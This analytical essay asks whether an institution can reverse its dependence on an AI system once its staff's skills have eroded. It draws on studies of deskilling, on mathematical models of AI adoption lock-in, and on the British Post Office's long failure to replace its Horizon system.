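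The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control held up well, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that manual flight requires, including keeping their mental picture up to date, which Casner called "flat-out intellectual work". Some lost track of the aircraft's position without a map display, the main example in Werfelman's *Use It or Lose It* (2015). Others struggled to decide which navigational step came next or to recognise that an instrument had failed.

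Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on these thinking tasks. The researchers concluded that pilots may keep the skill if they stay mentally engaged while they supervise the automation. The causation could also run the other way, since pilots with a weaker grasp of navigation may find it harder to stay interested.

Casner and colleagues had no scores from before the pilots came to rely on automation. They inferred a loss of skill because airline pilots must once have mastered these tasks to qualify. They also tested only sixteen pilots, and a larger study casts doubt on their reassuring finding about hand-flying. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an instrument landing by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Both findings can be true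 if hand-flying becomes less precise without practice but stays good enough to land the aircraft.

Most of the AI ally's work in the scenario is more like navigating a plane than steering it. A supply officer has to remember which depots are low, notice that a bridge closure affects next week's fuel, and decide what to send first. Drivers who have followed the AI's routes for two years can still drive, but the evidence from pilots suggests that the officers who used to plan those routes would have more difficulty doing their old job.

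### People who learned with AI

Students who use AI may never acquire a skill if the AI does the mental work through which they would have learned it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this "never-skilling", a term it traces to the doctors Berzin and Topol.

Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Over four 90-minute sessions, the students practised mathematics and then sat an exam without help. One group practised with books and notes, and another with a chat version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. A third group used a tutoring version, which the researchers supplied with teachers' solutions and instructed to give hints instead of answers.

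During practice, marks rose by 48% with the chat version and 127% with the tutor. On the exam, students who had used the chat version scored 17% lower than those who had used only their books. Many had simply asked it for the answers. Students who had used the tutor scored about the same as the book group, so their advantage in practice did not carry over.

Two experiments from 2026 found similar effects in adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. They were not significantly faster at the work. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things learned more than those who had it write the code. Shen and Tamkin did the research at Anthropic, which sells an AI assistant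 and had no obvious reason to want this result.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu and colleagues ran randomised trials with about 1,200 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes with an AI assistant, people working on their own did worse and gave up more readily than those who had not had one. People don't forget arithmetic in ten minutes, so at least part of the decline must come from less willingness to make an effort, and that willingness may return sooner than lost knowledge would.

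AI does not always hold beginners back. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors who had trained in colonoscopy either with an AI tool or conventionally. Those who had trained with the tool later scored better on quality measures when working independently. Six doctors are too few to settle much, but the result is plausible, because a tool that points out a growth the trainee missed teaches the trainee what growths look like, whereas a chatbot that solves a student's equation takes away the student's practice.

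### How quickly skill returns

None of these studies measured how long people take to recover a skill they have lost to an AI tool. To do so, researchers would have to show a loss, remove the tool for good and then test the same people repeatedly. The Polish centres kept their tool. Researchers in the Norwegian trial removed theirs but found no clear loss. On average, the experienced doctors' examinations in the last stage came about four months after those in the AI stage, so the trial could easily have missed a loss of skill that lasted a few weeks.

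Casner and colleagues did not retrain their pilots and test them again, so their study doesn't show how quickly lost skills return. The Turkish experiment doesn't show this either, because the students with the tutor had shown no loss and every exam came straight after practice. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, nevertheless count those students as having "recovered fully". Anyone who uses these results to model recovery mathematically therefore has to assume its speed.

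Older evidence suggests that trained people recover a skill faster than beginners learn it. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited until he had forgotten much of them, and found that he could relearn them faster than he had first learned them. The same effect probably applies to the supply officers, but its size may differ, because planning supplies for an army is a much richer skill than reciting syllables and two years is a long time to go without practice.

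A government could measure this before it committed to removal. The supply ministry might have twenty former planners plan one region's convoys by hand every week, while it recorded their errors and the hours they needed. After two months it would know whether they were improving, and roughly how fast. The test would cost little compared with a failed removal, and the AI could keep running throughout.

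### The US Navy's return to the stars

The US Navy has relearned celestial navigation, a skill it had let lapse. The navigator measures the height of the sun or stars above the horizon with a sextant, then uses tables to work out the ship's position. A good navigator can get within a mile or two. Satellite positioning (GPS) is accurate to a few metres and takes little effort, and in the late 1990s the Naval Academy stopped requiring its students to learn the older method.

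The Navy later changed its mind because an enemy could jam GPS signals or attack the satellites. It restored the training for ships' navigators in 2011, and the academy brought the subject back in 2015. The Navy kept GPS but wanted a fallback good enough to keep a ship from running aground. At first, the academy spent only a few hours of class time on the subject.

Many of the officers who took the new classes had never used a sextant, but the Navy as a whole was relearning the skill. It could do so because other people had preserved it. According to a 2015 report in the Capital Gazette, an Annapolis newspaper, the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and the Navy turned to it for help when restarting its own classes. The Naval Observatory had also continued to publish the yearly almanac that navigators need.

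A ministry that wanted to take supply planning back from an AI might have no such outside help. Merchant ships and armies navigate by the same stars, but no other organisation plans convoys between that government's depots. The ministry's task would also have changed. Unlike an old textbook on celestial navigation, which is still correct, a supply manual from before the war would describe depots that have since closed and an army half its current size.

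### What an institution knows beyond its people's skills

An institution can lose a skill even if none of its members do. Suppose the ministry has 200 trained planners when it adopts the AI, loses a tenth of those remaining each year, and trains no replacements. It would have 162 after two years and about 70 after ten. Each of the 70 might still plan a convoy well, but there would be too few of them to supply the army.

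Replacing staff who leave requires instructors and junior posts. People usually learn the job by doing the simple parts under supervision, such as planning one truck's route before planning a whole division's fuel supply. An AI is likely to take over the simple parts first, because they are the easiest to check. The ministry then stops hiring juniors, and some years later has nobody ready for promotion. Regular practice with the AI off, which van de Sande and colleagues recommended for hospitals, maintains the skills of existing staff but does not replace the juniors who were never hired.

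Written manuals preserve part of what an institution knows if somebody keeps them up to date, but they tend to record the steps of a procedure and leave out the reasons for them. The American nuclear weapons programme discovered this when it needed to make a material code-named Fogbank again after many years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that the programme had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The problem cost $69 million and delayed the refurbishment of a warhead by about a year.

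Better records might not have been enough. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, engineers who followed the old process for making Fogbank got poor results until they discovered that modern cleaning removed an impurity found in the original material. The impurity was essential, but Fogbank's original makers had not known that. The ministry could face the same difficulty with the extra winter fuel in its northern depots. If the AI left no reliable record of its reasons, even the best former planners would have to work them out or risk a winter without the fuel to see what happened.

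## Mathematical models of whether reliance on AI can be reversed

Nobody has measured how quickly people recover a skill they have lost to an AI tool, so several researchers have built mathematical models of how people learn, forget and choose their tools. How easy it is to return to unaided work in these models depends heavily on their assumptions.

Most of these models have bistability and hysteresis. A bistable system can settle into either of two lasting states under the same conditions. Hysteresis means that the state depends on the system's past, so restoring the old conditions need not restore the old state. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21 has both properties. At 20 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room last reached 18 or 21. Similarly, two ministries with access to the same AI might differ in how much they depend on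 it, with one employing skilled planners who seldom use it and the other employing planners who can no longer work without it.

### Learning, forgetting and copying

In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Renaud Lambiotte models a large group of people who do the same task, with or without AI. Each person has a skill *s* between 0 and 1, which is the quality of the work they can do unaided.

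| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from the work | *s* | *b* − *cx* |
| Rate at which skill changes | *λ*<sub>H</sub>(1 − *s*) | −*λ*<sub>A</sub>*s* |

Here *b* is the benefit of AI-assisted work, on a scale where the benefit of expert work is 1, and *x* is the share of people using AI. The term *cx* is the value that AI-assisted work loses as more people produce similar results. This loss matters more for essays than for fuel deliveries. Lambiotte sets *c* to zero for his main results.

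In the second row, practice closes a fixed fraction of the gap between a person's skill and full expertise in each unit of time, while using AI removes a fixed fraction of their remaining skill. In the main example both rates are 0.2, so each fraction is about 18%. One unit of time is the average interval at which people reconsider how they work.

When workers reconsider whether to use AI, they look at a randomly chosen colleague and copy that person's choice with a probability of one half plus 0.4 times the difference between the colleague's payoff and their own. A supply planner earning 0.6 with AI who looks at an expert earning 1 without it will switch with a probability of 0.66. But the planner sees only what the expert earns now, and after switching will earn a payoff that depends on their own eroded skill.

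### Why dependent users return so late

Suppose first that everyone is an expert with a skill of 1, and one person tries the AI and earns *b*. The others tend to adopt it only if *b* is greater than 1, which means the AI does better than an expert.

Now suppose everyone has used AI for so long that their skill is close to zero. One person, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, stops using it. At first the holdout earns almost nothing, but skill returns with practice and reaches 1 − exp(−*λt*) after time *t*. Meanwhile the holdout keeps looking at colleagues who use AI and may go back to it. Unaided work spreads only if each holdout wins over more than one colleague, on average, before returning to AI. Lambiotte proves that this happens exactly when the holdout's skill, averaged over the time without AI, is greater than *b*.

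If payoffs had almost no influence on choices, holdouts would return to AI about half the times they reconsidered, a rate of 0.5 per unit of time. Their average skill would be the relearning rate divided by the sum of the relearning and return rates, 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29. In the main example, payoffs do influence choices, so the least skilled holdouts return to AI soonest, which raises the average to 0.32.

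When the AI's benefit is between 0.32 and 1, a group can remain either expert or dependent on AI. A group of experts would not adopt an AI with a benefit of 0.6, but a group that already depended on it would keep it, even though each member could earn 1 after relearning the work. No member does so alone because they would earn so little in the first weeks without AI.

In this calculation, the point of return depends on the speed of relearning but not the speed of forgetting, because a holdout with no skill left starts from zero however quickly the skill was lost. When Lambiotte doubled the relearning rate to 0.4, the point of return rose from 0.32 to 0.49. When he compared forgetting rates of 0.1 and 0.4 in simulations of 10,000 AI users, with 20 holdouts added, the point of return did not change. A ministry that wants to be able to reverse its reliance on AI would therefore gain more from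 good retraining than from an AI designed to slow the loss of skill.

Forgetting matters earlier, while some people still work unaided. At a benefit of 0.6, raising the forgetting rate from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the tipping point towards full dependence from about 71% of people using AI to 48%. These figures assume that people's skills have already adjusted to the way they work.

The outcome also depends on who has the skill. Suppose two groups each have 70% of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6, and everyone is either an expert or has no skill. In one group, all the non-users and 43% of the AI users are experts. In the other, half of the non-users and 64% of the AI users are. According to the boundary Lambiotte fitted to his simulations, the first group gives up AI and the second becomes wholly dependent on it. Experts who still work unaided show their colleagues that working without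 AI is worthwhile, while the skill of those using AI is hidden and shrinking. On this account, a ministry that kept thirty planners off the system entirely would be better placed to give up AI than one with the same total skill spread among its users.

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, independently built a very similar model and found the same two states. They also found that the range in which both states can last shrinks when people stick with one way of working for longer. In their example, the range runs from 0.33 to 0.92 if everyone has the average skill, but only from 0.79 to 0.96 if the model tracks individuals who keep to their choice for about as long as skills take to adapt. People who stay off AI for long enough become good at the work, and others copy them. The drawback is a workforce split between experts and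 people who can do very little unaided.

### How long a crisis has to last

A war can temporarily make fast supply planning worth more than careful expert planning. Lambiotte tests such a change by raising the benefit from 0.6 to 1.2 for a limited time, then returning it to 0.6. In this test, people also choose at random 2% of the times they reconsider, so a few are always trying the other method. This randomness narrows the range of benefit values in which both states can last to between 0.48 and 0.82, which still includes 0.6.

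He ran 20 simulations for each length of the rise. After a rise of 15 units of time, every group went back to working mostly without AI. After 16 units, 30% of the groups stayed dependent, and after 17 all of them did. In the dependent groups, so many people had lost so much skill that unaided work yielded less than 0.6 when the benefit fell back, and the AI still looked like the better choice.

Lambiotte suggests, as an illustration, that people might reconsider their use of AI about once a week. Skills would then adapt over about five weeks, and a crisis of about 16 weeks would be long enough to cause lock-in. If people reconsidered monthly, the same result would correspond to a crisis of 16 months. He did not fit the model to data, so these figures are not forecasts for any actual institution.

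The critical length also depends on the other assumptions. It rises to about 24 units if people experiment a quarter as often, because there are fewer early AI users for others to copy. It falls to 11 if skills erode four times as fast, and rises to 37 if they erode a quarter as fast. Part of the delay comes from the time AI use takes to spread by copying. The government in the scenario skipped that stage by giving the AI to the whole supply service at once, so it would probably reach lock-in sooner.

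### A threshold near 0.85

*The Enrichment Paradox*, by Park and colleagues, is a more pessimistic model. It follows a society's capability *H* and the share *D* of its tasks that people delegate to AI:

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

In the first equation, people learn at a rate *α* from the tasks they still do and forget at a rate *β* as they delegate. In the second, they delegate more when the AI's capability *K* is greater than their own and when average delegation around them (*D̄*) is higher.

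Park and colleagues simulated 100 people at different values of *K*, the AI's capability as a fraction of an expert's. People kept more than 80% of their own capability when *K* was below 0.8, but 59% at 0.85 and only 16% at 0.9. Park and colleagues place the threshold at about 0.85, where capability falls most steeply. The threshold results from random variation among the simulated people, some of whom drift so far into dependence that they do not return. Without that variation, a skilled society can last in the model until *K* reaches 1, which is also the point at which experts adopt AI in Lambiotte's model.

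The evidence for the threshold is thin. Park and colleagues based each forgetting rate on a single measured decline, drawn from studies of students, doctors, drivers and pilots. They also fitted the first equation to 102 school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The fit is close, but many other things changed in those countries over the same two decades, and none of the countries gave up the internet, so the scores cannot be used to test recovery. They acknowledge that the data support their rates of decay but not the existence of the threshold, which they call "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact".

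Even if the threshold is real, it would not help a victor much in deciding which AI systems are safe to keep. In the paper's comparison of test scores, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and later models scored between 0.94 and 0.96. The paper warns that such tests may overstate competence at real work, but almost any system capable enough to run an army's supplies would probably still exceed the threshold.

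The paper proposes compulsory practice as a remedy. It reports that doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more capability when *K* is 0.9. This is a relative increase, with capability settling at 0.305 instead of 0.159. Both values are below 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience, which people reached only when they did 40% of tasks unaided.

Real skills may need less practice than this rule implies. Airline pilots often fly by hand for only a few minutes of each flight, yet Casner and colleagues found a much smaller loss of manual control than we would expect if skill closely tracked the share of work done by hand. The pilots' trouble with navigation fits the rule better.

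### Why recovery is so slow in that model

According to Park and colleagues, a society that delegated a capability for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover it. This pessimistic estimate comes from the factor (*H* + *ε*) in the learning term, which makes the speed of learning depend on the skill people already have. If *ε* is zero and capability has fallen to zero, the learning term is zero and practice cannot restore the capability. A small *ε* represents whatever training remains available to people who have lost the skill.

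Much depends on this factor when the equation is solved without the AI and with the paper's usual learning rate of 0.05 per step.

| Assumption about learning | Steps to regain 80% of capability from zero |
|---|---|
| Learning needs existing skill, no outside training (*ε* = 0) | Never |
| Learning needs existing skill, little training (*ε* = 0.01) | 119 |
| Learning needs existing skill, more training (*ε* = 0.25) | 49 |
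| Learning does not depend on existing skill | 32 |

The last row uses the same kind of learning rule as Lambiotte. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a study of how AI changes workforce skills, uses another version of that rule, taken from Caosun and Aral. With the same people and learning rate, removing one assumption turns a permanent loss into a fairly quick recovery.

Even with that assumption, the figures do not support a recovery lasting centuries. The supplement to Park and colleagues gives about 2,000 steps for capability to climb from zero to one half with *ε* at 0.01. Their main text gives a recovery time of 77.8 at the same value, and solving the equation gives about 92 steps to one half. The 2,000-step figure seems to assume that recovery continues at its very slow initial rate, but in the model it speeds up as skill returns. Losing the capability also takes a long time. At the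 paper's usual forgetting rate, people who delegated everything would take about 154 steps to fall from full capability to 1%.

Which rule is more realistic depends on who has to learn. Individuals can learn a skill from nothing, but an institution may be closer to the rule in *The Enrichment Paradox*, because a ministry with no planners left has nobody to teach new ones. In some of their simulations, Park and colleagues replace 2% of people at each step with newcomers who start at the group's average capability. This makes the problem worse, because each generation starts lower as the average falls.

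The two rules also give different results for long wars. In Lambiotte's main example, a planner who has used AI for 16 weeks keeps only 4% of their skill and needs 7.8 weeks of practice to get back to 80%. After two years of war, recovery still takes only 8 weeks, because the planner had hardly any skill left to lose after the first 16 weeks. Under the other rule, with no outside training, every further ten steps of full delegation add about six steps to the recovery. In that case a long war does lasting damage, which a ministry could limit by keeping a school open to train planners.

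### What an order can change

The models described so far assume that people decide for themselves whether to use AI. A victorious government could override that choice, since its cabinet can order every planner off the system on the same day. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a model in which two lasting outcomes exist only when people adjust their reliance to how well the AI performs. If someone fixes the amount of delegation from outside, human skill always settles at a single level, whatever happened before. With no delegation, it returns to the maximum from any starting point above zero.

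An order therefore solves the holdout's problem, because nobody can drift back after a bad week. But it does not make the planners relearn the work any faster. If they start with no skill and practise continuously, their skill after a time *t* is

*s*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*λt*)

Setting *s* to 0.8 gives *t* = ln 5/*λ*, or about 1.6 divided by the relearning rate. At the rate of 0.2 in Lambiotte's example, this is about 8 units of time, or eight weeks on his illustrative scale, and halving the rate would double the time.

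| Time over which skill adapts (1/*λ*) | To regain half | To regain 80% | To regain 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 3.5 weeks | 8 weeks | 15 weeks |
| 6 months | 4 months | 10 months | 18 months |
| 2 years | 1.4 years | 3.2 years | 6 years |

Frigerio and colleagues cite earlier research estimating that unused cognitive skills have a half-life of weeks to months. If people relearned skills as fast as they forget them, which nobody has shown, the cases in the first two rows would be more likely than the others.

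The trial with twenty former planners suggested earlier would give the ministry its own figure. If they started at 30% of their old standard and reached 50% after two months, under Lambiotte's rule they would need about five and a half more months to reach 80%. Planners who start with very little skill would also help show which learning rule fits. Lambiotte's rule is closer if their progress is fastest in the first weeks and then slows, but if it starts slowly and then picks up, existing skill is probably speeding up learning, as Park and colleagues assume.

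An order to reduce reliance on AI, rather than end it, would restore much less skill. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, if forgetting is twice as strong as learning, a person who delegates half of all tasks settles at a third of full skill, and one who delegates 80% settles at 11%. In Lambiotte's model, if learning and forgetting have equal rates, people who spent a fifth of their time working unaided would average about a fifth of full skill. Regular practice on this scale could help staff keep a few functions running in an emergency, but it would not prepare them to take over from the AI.

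The cabinet would also have to keep paying for practice while the AI was available and doing the work better. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes this choice for a firm deciding how much to involve its employees in the work. Involving them lowers output today because the AI is more productive when it functions, but the main benefit is a workforce that can cope if the AI fails. A finance ministry looking for savings after a war might well cut the practice programme first.

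How long the ban has to last depends on the AI's benefit in peacetime. If that benefit falls to 0.6, the skill of planners relearning at a rate of 0.2 passes that level after about 4.6 weeks. They then do better without the AI, and copying helps the government even if it lifts the ban. If the benefit stays above 1, planners would do better with the AI even after recovering all their prewar skills, so they would go back to it, or to a rival system, as soon as the government allowed them to.

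## The Post Office's Horizon system, kept in use after its faults were known

An institution can decide to give up a system, set a date and still depend on it years later. The British Post Office first tried to replace Horizon, the computer system in its branches, in 2013. In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could have caused losses that the Post Office had blamed on the people running its branches. Almost seven years later, the branches still used Horizon.

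Staff use Horizon to sell stamps, accept parcels, pay out cash from customers' bank accounts and provide government services such as passport applications. It also keeps each branch's accounts. The Post Office introduced it in 1999 to replace mainly manual bookkeeping, using software from ICL, which later became part of Fujitsu. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of the branches, and the Post Office made them pay for shortfalls in their accounts.

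Faults in Horizon sometimes made it look as if money was missing. The Post Office told each subpostmaster who complained that nobody else had the problem, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office paid IBM millions when it ended proposed contract*. It relied on Horizon's figures to prosecute many subpostmasters. Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal* (2026), puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at around 1,000. Some victims went to prison and some killed themselves. In 2019, the High Court ruled that Horizon contained "bugs, errors and defects" and that there was a "material risk" that it had caused the shortfalls, according to The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year*.

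### The attempt to move to IBM

The first plan to replace Horizon had little to do with its faults. Shaun Turner, a former Post Office executive, told the public inquiry into the scandal that Horizon was old technology and that the Post Office wanted a system that made it easier to launch new products. In 2013 the Post Office began moving to a group of suppliers in which IBM would provide the new branch software. An anonymous source who worked on Post Office IT at the time told Computer Weekly that IBM had a signed contract and had started on the design. The Post Office cancelled the project in 2015 and, according to the source, paid IBM millions of pounds for the work it had done.

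Turner had heard that managers were worried about the cost and whether the suppliers could deliver on time. The project covered new equipment and data centres as well as software. The anonymous source said another reason was that Fujitsu lobbied Paula Vennells, then the chief executive, every week to persuade her that leaving was a mistake. This claim rests on one person's word, and the Post Office would not comment on it. Both accounts could be true, because a supplier's warnings are more persuasive when the project really is risky.

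### Why Horizon survived the judgment

After the 2019 judgment, the Post Office could not switch Horizon off without a replacement, because it had no other way to record transactions in more than 11,000 branches. Many of those transactions moved money in and out of customers' bank accounts. The judge had also found the version then in use considerably more reliable than earlier ones, which made an emergency removal harder to justify.

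Much of the harm came from how the Post Office used Horizon's figures, and it could change how it used them without replacing any software. The wrongful convictions date from 1999 to 2015. When the Post Office extended Fujitsu's contract in November 2024, it removed Fujitsu's duty to support prosecutions and other court cases. An institution that distrusts a system can make it less dangerous by giving its output less weight. But this did not fix Horizon's faults. In a 2024 survey for the inquiry, about seven in ten of the subpostmasters who responded said they had seen an unexplained discrepancy since January 2020.

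### New Branch IT

In 2021 the Post Office set out to leave Fujitsu in stages. It planned to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to a cloud provider by March 2023 while developing a replacement, New Branch IT, largely in-house. Nick Read, the chief executive, warned that a safe move would take time but said "the direction is set", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *End of the road for Post Office IT system that destroyed lives*.

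The move to the cloud failed first. The Post Office's procurement notice *Extension of Horizon Data Centre Operations and Central Network Services* (2023) attributes the failure to "fundamental technical challenges" that the Post Office could not overcome at a reasonable cost. The Post Office went back to Fujitsu's data centres, which it had expected to close, and then had to pay to stop them becoming obsolete.

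New Branch IT lasted longer and had larger problems. Its budget rose from £180 million to £1.1 billion and its timetable slipped by up to five years, according to Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued?*. In 2024 the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which reviewed major projects for the government, rated the project "currently unachievable". Chris Brocklesby, who had led the Post Office's transformation, told the inquiry that branches could start receiving the new system in June 2026 at the earliest, and that Horizon would close at the end of 2028 if everything went to plan.

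The board learned of some of the problems late. Henry Staunton, a former chair, told the inquiry that the board learned only after he received an anonymous letter in June 2023 that the budget had risen from over £300 million to over £800 million. Because the increase was so large, he thought someone must have deliberately withheld the information.

The Post Office stopped developing its replacement for Horizon in November 2024. Computing's *Post Office halts development of Horizon replacement, facing backlash* reported that the software was by then easier to use than Horizon but "not fast enough", and that it could process only domestic mail. New screens, keyboards and printers for it were sitting in a warehouse. In May 2025 the Post Office confirmed that it would buy a system from outside suppliers instead.

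### Five extensions for Fujitsu

Each delay in replacing Horizon led to another agreement with Fujitsu. The Post Office's *IT services* (2021) records the first agreement after the judgment, and two 2025 notices, both titled *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement*, record the fourth and fifth.

| Agreed | What Fujitsu would keep providing | Until | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Horizon, without the data centres | March 2024, with an optional further year | £42.5 million |
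| April 2023 | The data centres and central network | March 2024 | £16.5 million |
| November 2023 | The same, with work to renew them | March 2025 | About £36 million |
| November 2024 | Horizon, with £21 million of upgrades | March 2026 | £63 million |
| November 2025 | Horizon, with £3 million of upgrades | March 2027 | £41 million |

Together these come to about £199 million. The Post Office originally valued the contract at £846.7 million, and by November 2025 the total had reached £2.479 billion. Procurement rules limit how much a public body can add to a contract without a competition, but the Post Office measured each extension separately against half of the original value. The last two came to 7.4 and 4.8 per cent, both well below the limit.

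The notices do not show Fujitsu raising its price once the Post Office had nowhere else to go, although economic theory predicts that it would. Without the upgrades, the main services cost about £42 million for the year from April 2025 and £38 million for the year after. Fujitsu was under heavy public criticism by then and was not eager to stay. The Post Office had been asking it to continue beyond March 2025 since at least November 2023, the date of an exchange in Walton's *Email regarding POL's request to extend use of Horizon services*. At one stage the Post Office wanted five more years, at a cost of up to £180 million. Fujitsu replied that it would continue only if the Post Office had a credible plan to replace Horizon. A dependent institution may therefore have to worry about its supplier leaving too early as well as charging too much.

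### The position in late 2026

The new plan separates leaving Fujitsu from leaving Horizon. Accenture, a consultancy, will take over running Horizon and build the central part of its replacement under a £322.8 million contract. OneView Commerce, an American retail software company, will supply the system for branch counters for £169.2 million. The Post Office announced the awards in May 2026 but had postponed signing the counter contract three times by 30 June, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026). It signed that contract later that summer and hired a third company, Escher, to provide software for configuring individual transactions.

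The Post Office said in *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme* that it was still working out detailed timelines. According to the Arabic news site Alteef's summary of a Computer Weekly interview, the Post Office's chief technology officer expected Fujitsu to leave eight to twelve months after the main contracts were signed and Horizon to be gone by 2030. That puts Fujitsu's departure between the spring and late summer of 2027, although its contract ends on 31 March. The Post Office had warned in November 2025 that it might need a further six to twelve months, and the BBC's sources thought Fujitsu could still be there in 2028.

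Leaving Fujitsu has made the Post Office more dependent on Accenture, which also worked on New Branch IT. The value of that work rose from £27 million to £50 million in 2024 because changing supplier would have been "very disruptive", according to PublicTechnology's *Post Office spends millions more on deal to replace Horizon*. In February 2026 Accenture received another £54 million contract without a tender. The Post Office did not answer when The Stack asked about the risk of lock-in for *Post Office skips tender to spend another 54m with Accenture*.

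### Old code, Fujitsu's knowledge and poor management

Some of the obstacles were technical. Horizon combines five systems, covering retail, mail, banking, other financial services and government services. It uses outdated versions of programming languages, and it was built as a single block, which makes any part difficult to change without affecting the rest. It also has to work with outside systems, because the Post Office provides services for more than 30 banks, building societies and credit unions. A replacement that could not pay out cash would be of little use to a village branch. The failed cloud move is the best evidence that these difficulties were real, because the Post Office had wanted it to succeed and gained nothing by giving up.

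The Post Office had a reason to stress these difficulties in its procurement notices, however, because it could extend the contract without a competition only if it showed that economic or technical reasons prevented a change of supplier. In both notices of 2025 it wrote that it "would not be possible to simply hand this system over to another supplier". The next year it hired Accenture for what it called a "walk in and take over" exercise. Both statements can be true, because a handover that takes a year or more cannot be completed in the months before a contract expires. In that case, the obstacle was partly that the Post Office had left itself too little time.

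Another obstacle was that Fujitsu knew things about Horizon that nobody else did. The Post Office warned in 2021 that a new supplier might not receive all of Fujitsu's know-how, and that year's extension added a process for getting access to some of Fujitsu's intellectual property. The 2026 plan goes further. Accenture would take on "the knowledge, ways of working and key people", according to the Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme*. Moving the people is probably the surest way to transfer unwritten knowledge, but it needs Fujitsu's cooperation. A government removing an AI system might have nobody with such knowledge to hire.

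Management was a bigger cause of New Branch IT's failure. Public Digital, a consultancy, interviewed 47 Post Office employees in 2024, including board members, and found that too few senior leaders had experience of a project this large. The team was largely copying Horizon instead of finding out what branches needed. The group that designed the system around its users had shrunk from 20 people to four. Developers had tested the system mainly in branches that the Post Office managed itself, rather than in the more typical rural branches run by subpostmasters. Much of the early code was poor, and one interviewee said the system looked good but had problems underneath.

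It is harder to tell how far a lack of money kept Horizon in use. A government spokesperson blamed this on "past under-investment", and the Treasury had not approved the full £1.1 billion for New Branch IT when the Post Office halted the project. But Public Digital warned that "throwing ever more resources at the programme will not solve its problems". More money in 2015 might have saved the IBM project, but by 2024 the Post Office lacked people who could spend it well.

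### Whether better management could have replaced it sooner

The Post Office's own timetable is the best evidence that it could have left Fujitsu much earlier. It opened the competition to take over Horizon in the summer of 2025, chose Accenture within a year and expects Fujitsu to leave by about the summer of 2027, which would be about two years after the process began. If it had started in January 2020, just after the judgment, and moved at the same pace, Fujitsu could have left in early 2022, more than a year before its contract was first due to expire.

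The Post Office made Fujitsu's departure depend on New Branch IT, the software meant to replace Horizon, so every delay to the replacement also kept Fujitsu in place longer. It had a reason for this in 2021, because if the replacement was coming soon, hiring another company to run Horizon in the meantime would have meant two risky handovers within two or three years. That reasoning was sound only if New Branch IT arrived roughly on time, and the Post Office kept to it for years after it should have had doubts.

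The Post Office could also have bought its counter software earlier. Public Digital could not see why it was building a till system from scratch. Escher says more than 30 postal organisations have used its software. The Post Office replied that no product on the market met all its needs without significant adaptation. Even so, adapting a working product might have been quicker than writing a new one, which after three years handled only domestic mail.

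Better management may not have been enough. The IBM project used outside suppliers and still collapsed. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority concluded in 2024 that the Post Office could not solve some of the problems by itself. The two-year estimate includes a forecast from an organisation that has missed most of its earlier forecasts.

Better managers could probably have replaced Fujitsu several years sooner, but replacing Horizon would have taken longer. The present plan allows about five years from the start of the competition to Horizon's removal, so if the same plan had begun in 2020 and stayed on schedule, it would have finished around 2025.

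### Old systems that no scandal touched

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has had similar trouble with its Individual Master File, which holds the official tax accounts of individual Americans. Programmers wrote it in the 1960s, much of it in assembly language, which is closely tied to a particular type of machine and is now learned by few programmers. The IRS began work on a replacement around 2000 and moved some simple tax returns onto it, but stopped expanding it about a decade later in favour of a second project. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported that the IRS had suspended parts of the second project to put resources into other priorities. The IRS no longer had a schedule for meeting its target of replacing the file by 2030.

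No court had found that the file produced false debts, and the IRS has relied heavily on its own programmers to maintain it. Neither a scandal nor one supplier's interests can therefore explain the delays. The IRS has to process returns every year whatever happens to the replacement, so staff and money tend to go to the system that already works.

Britain's Police National Computer, which officers use to check criminal records, dates from 1974. Fujitsu maintains it too, so it is weaker evidence about the role of suppliers, but it shows how long an old system can run alongside its replacement. The government meant to replace it by 2020. Six years later it was paying for both systems, according to Clubic's *Le Royaume-Uni paie 9,5 millions de livres pour maintenir un système* (2026). The new system already handles queries about people, vehicles and property, but the organisations that use the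 old system still have to connect to the new one. The government expects to retire the 1974 system in late 2027 or early 2028, once police forces confirm that they can work without it.

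## The removal of Huawei equipment from telephone networks

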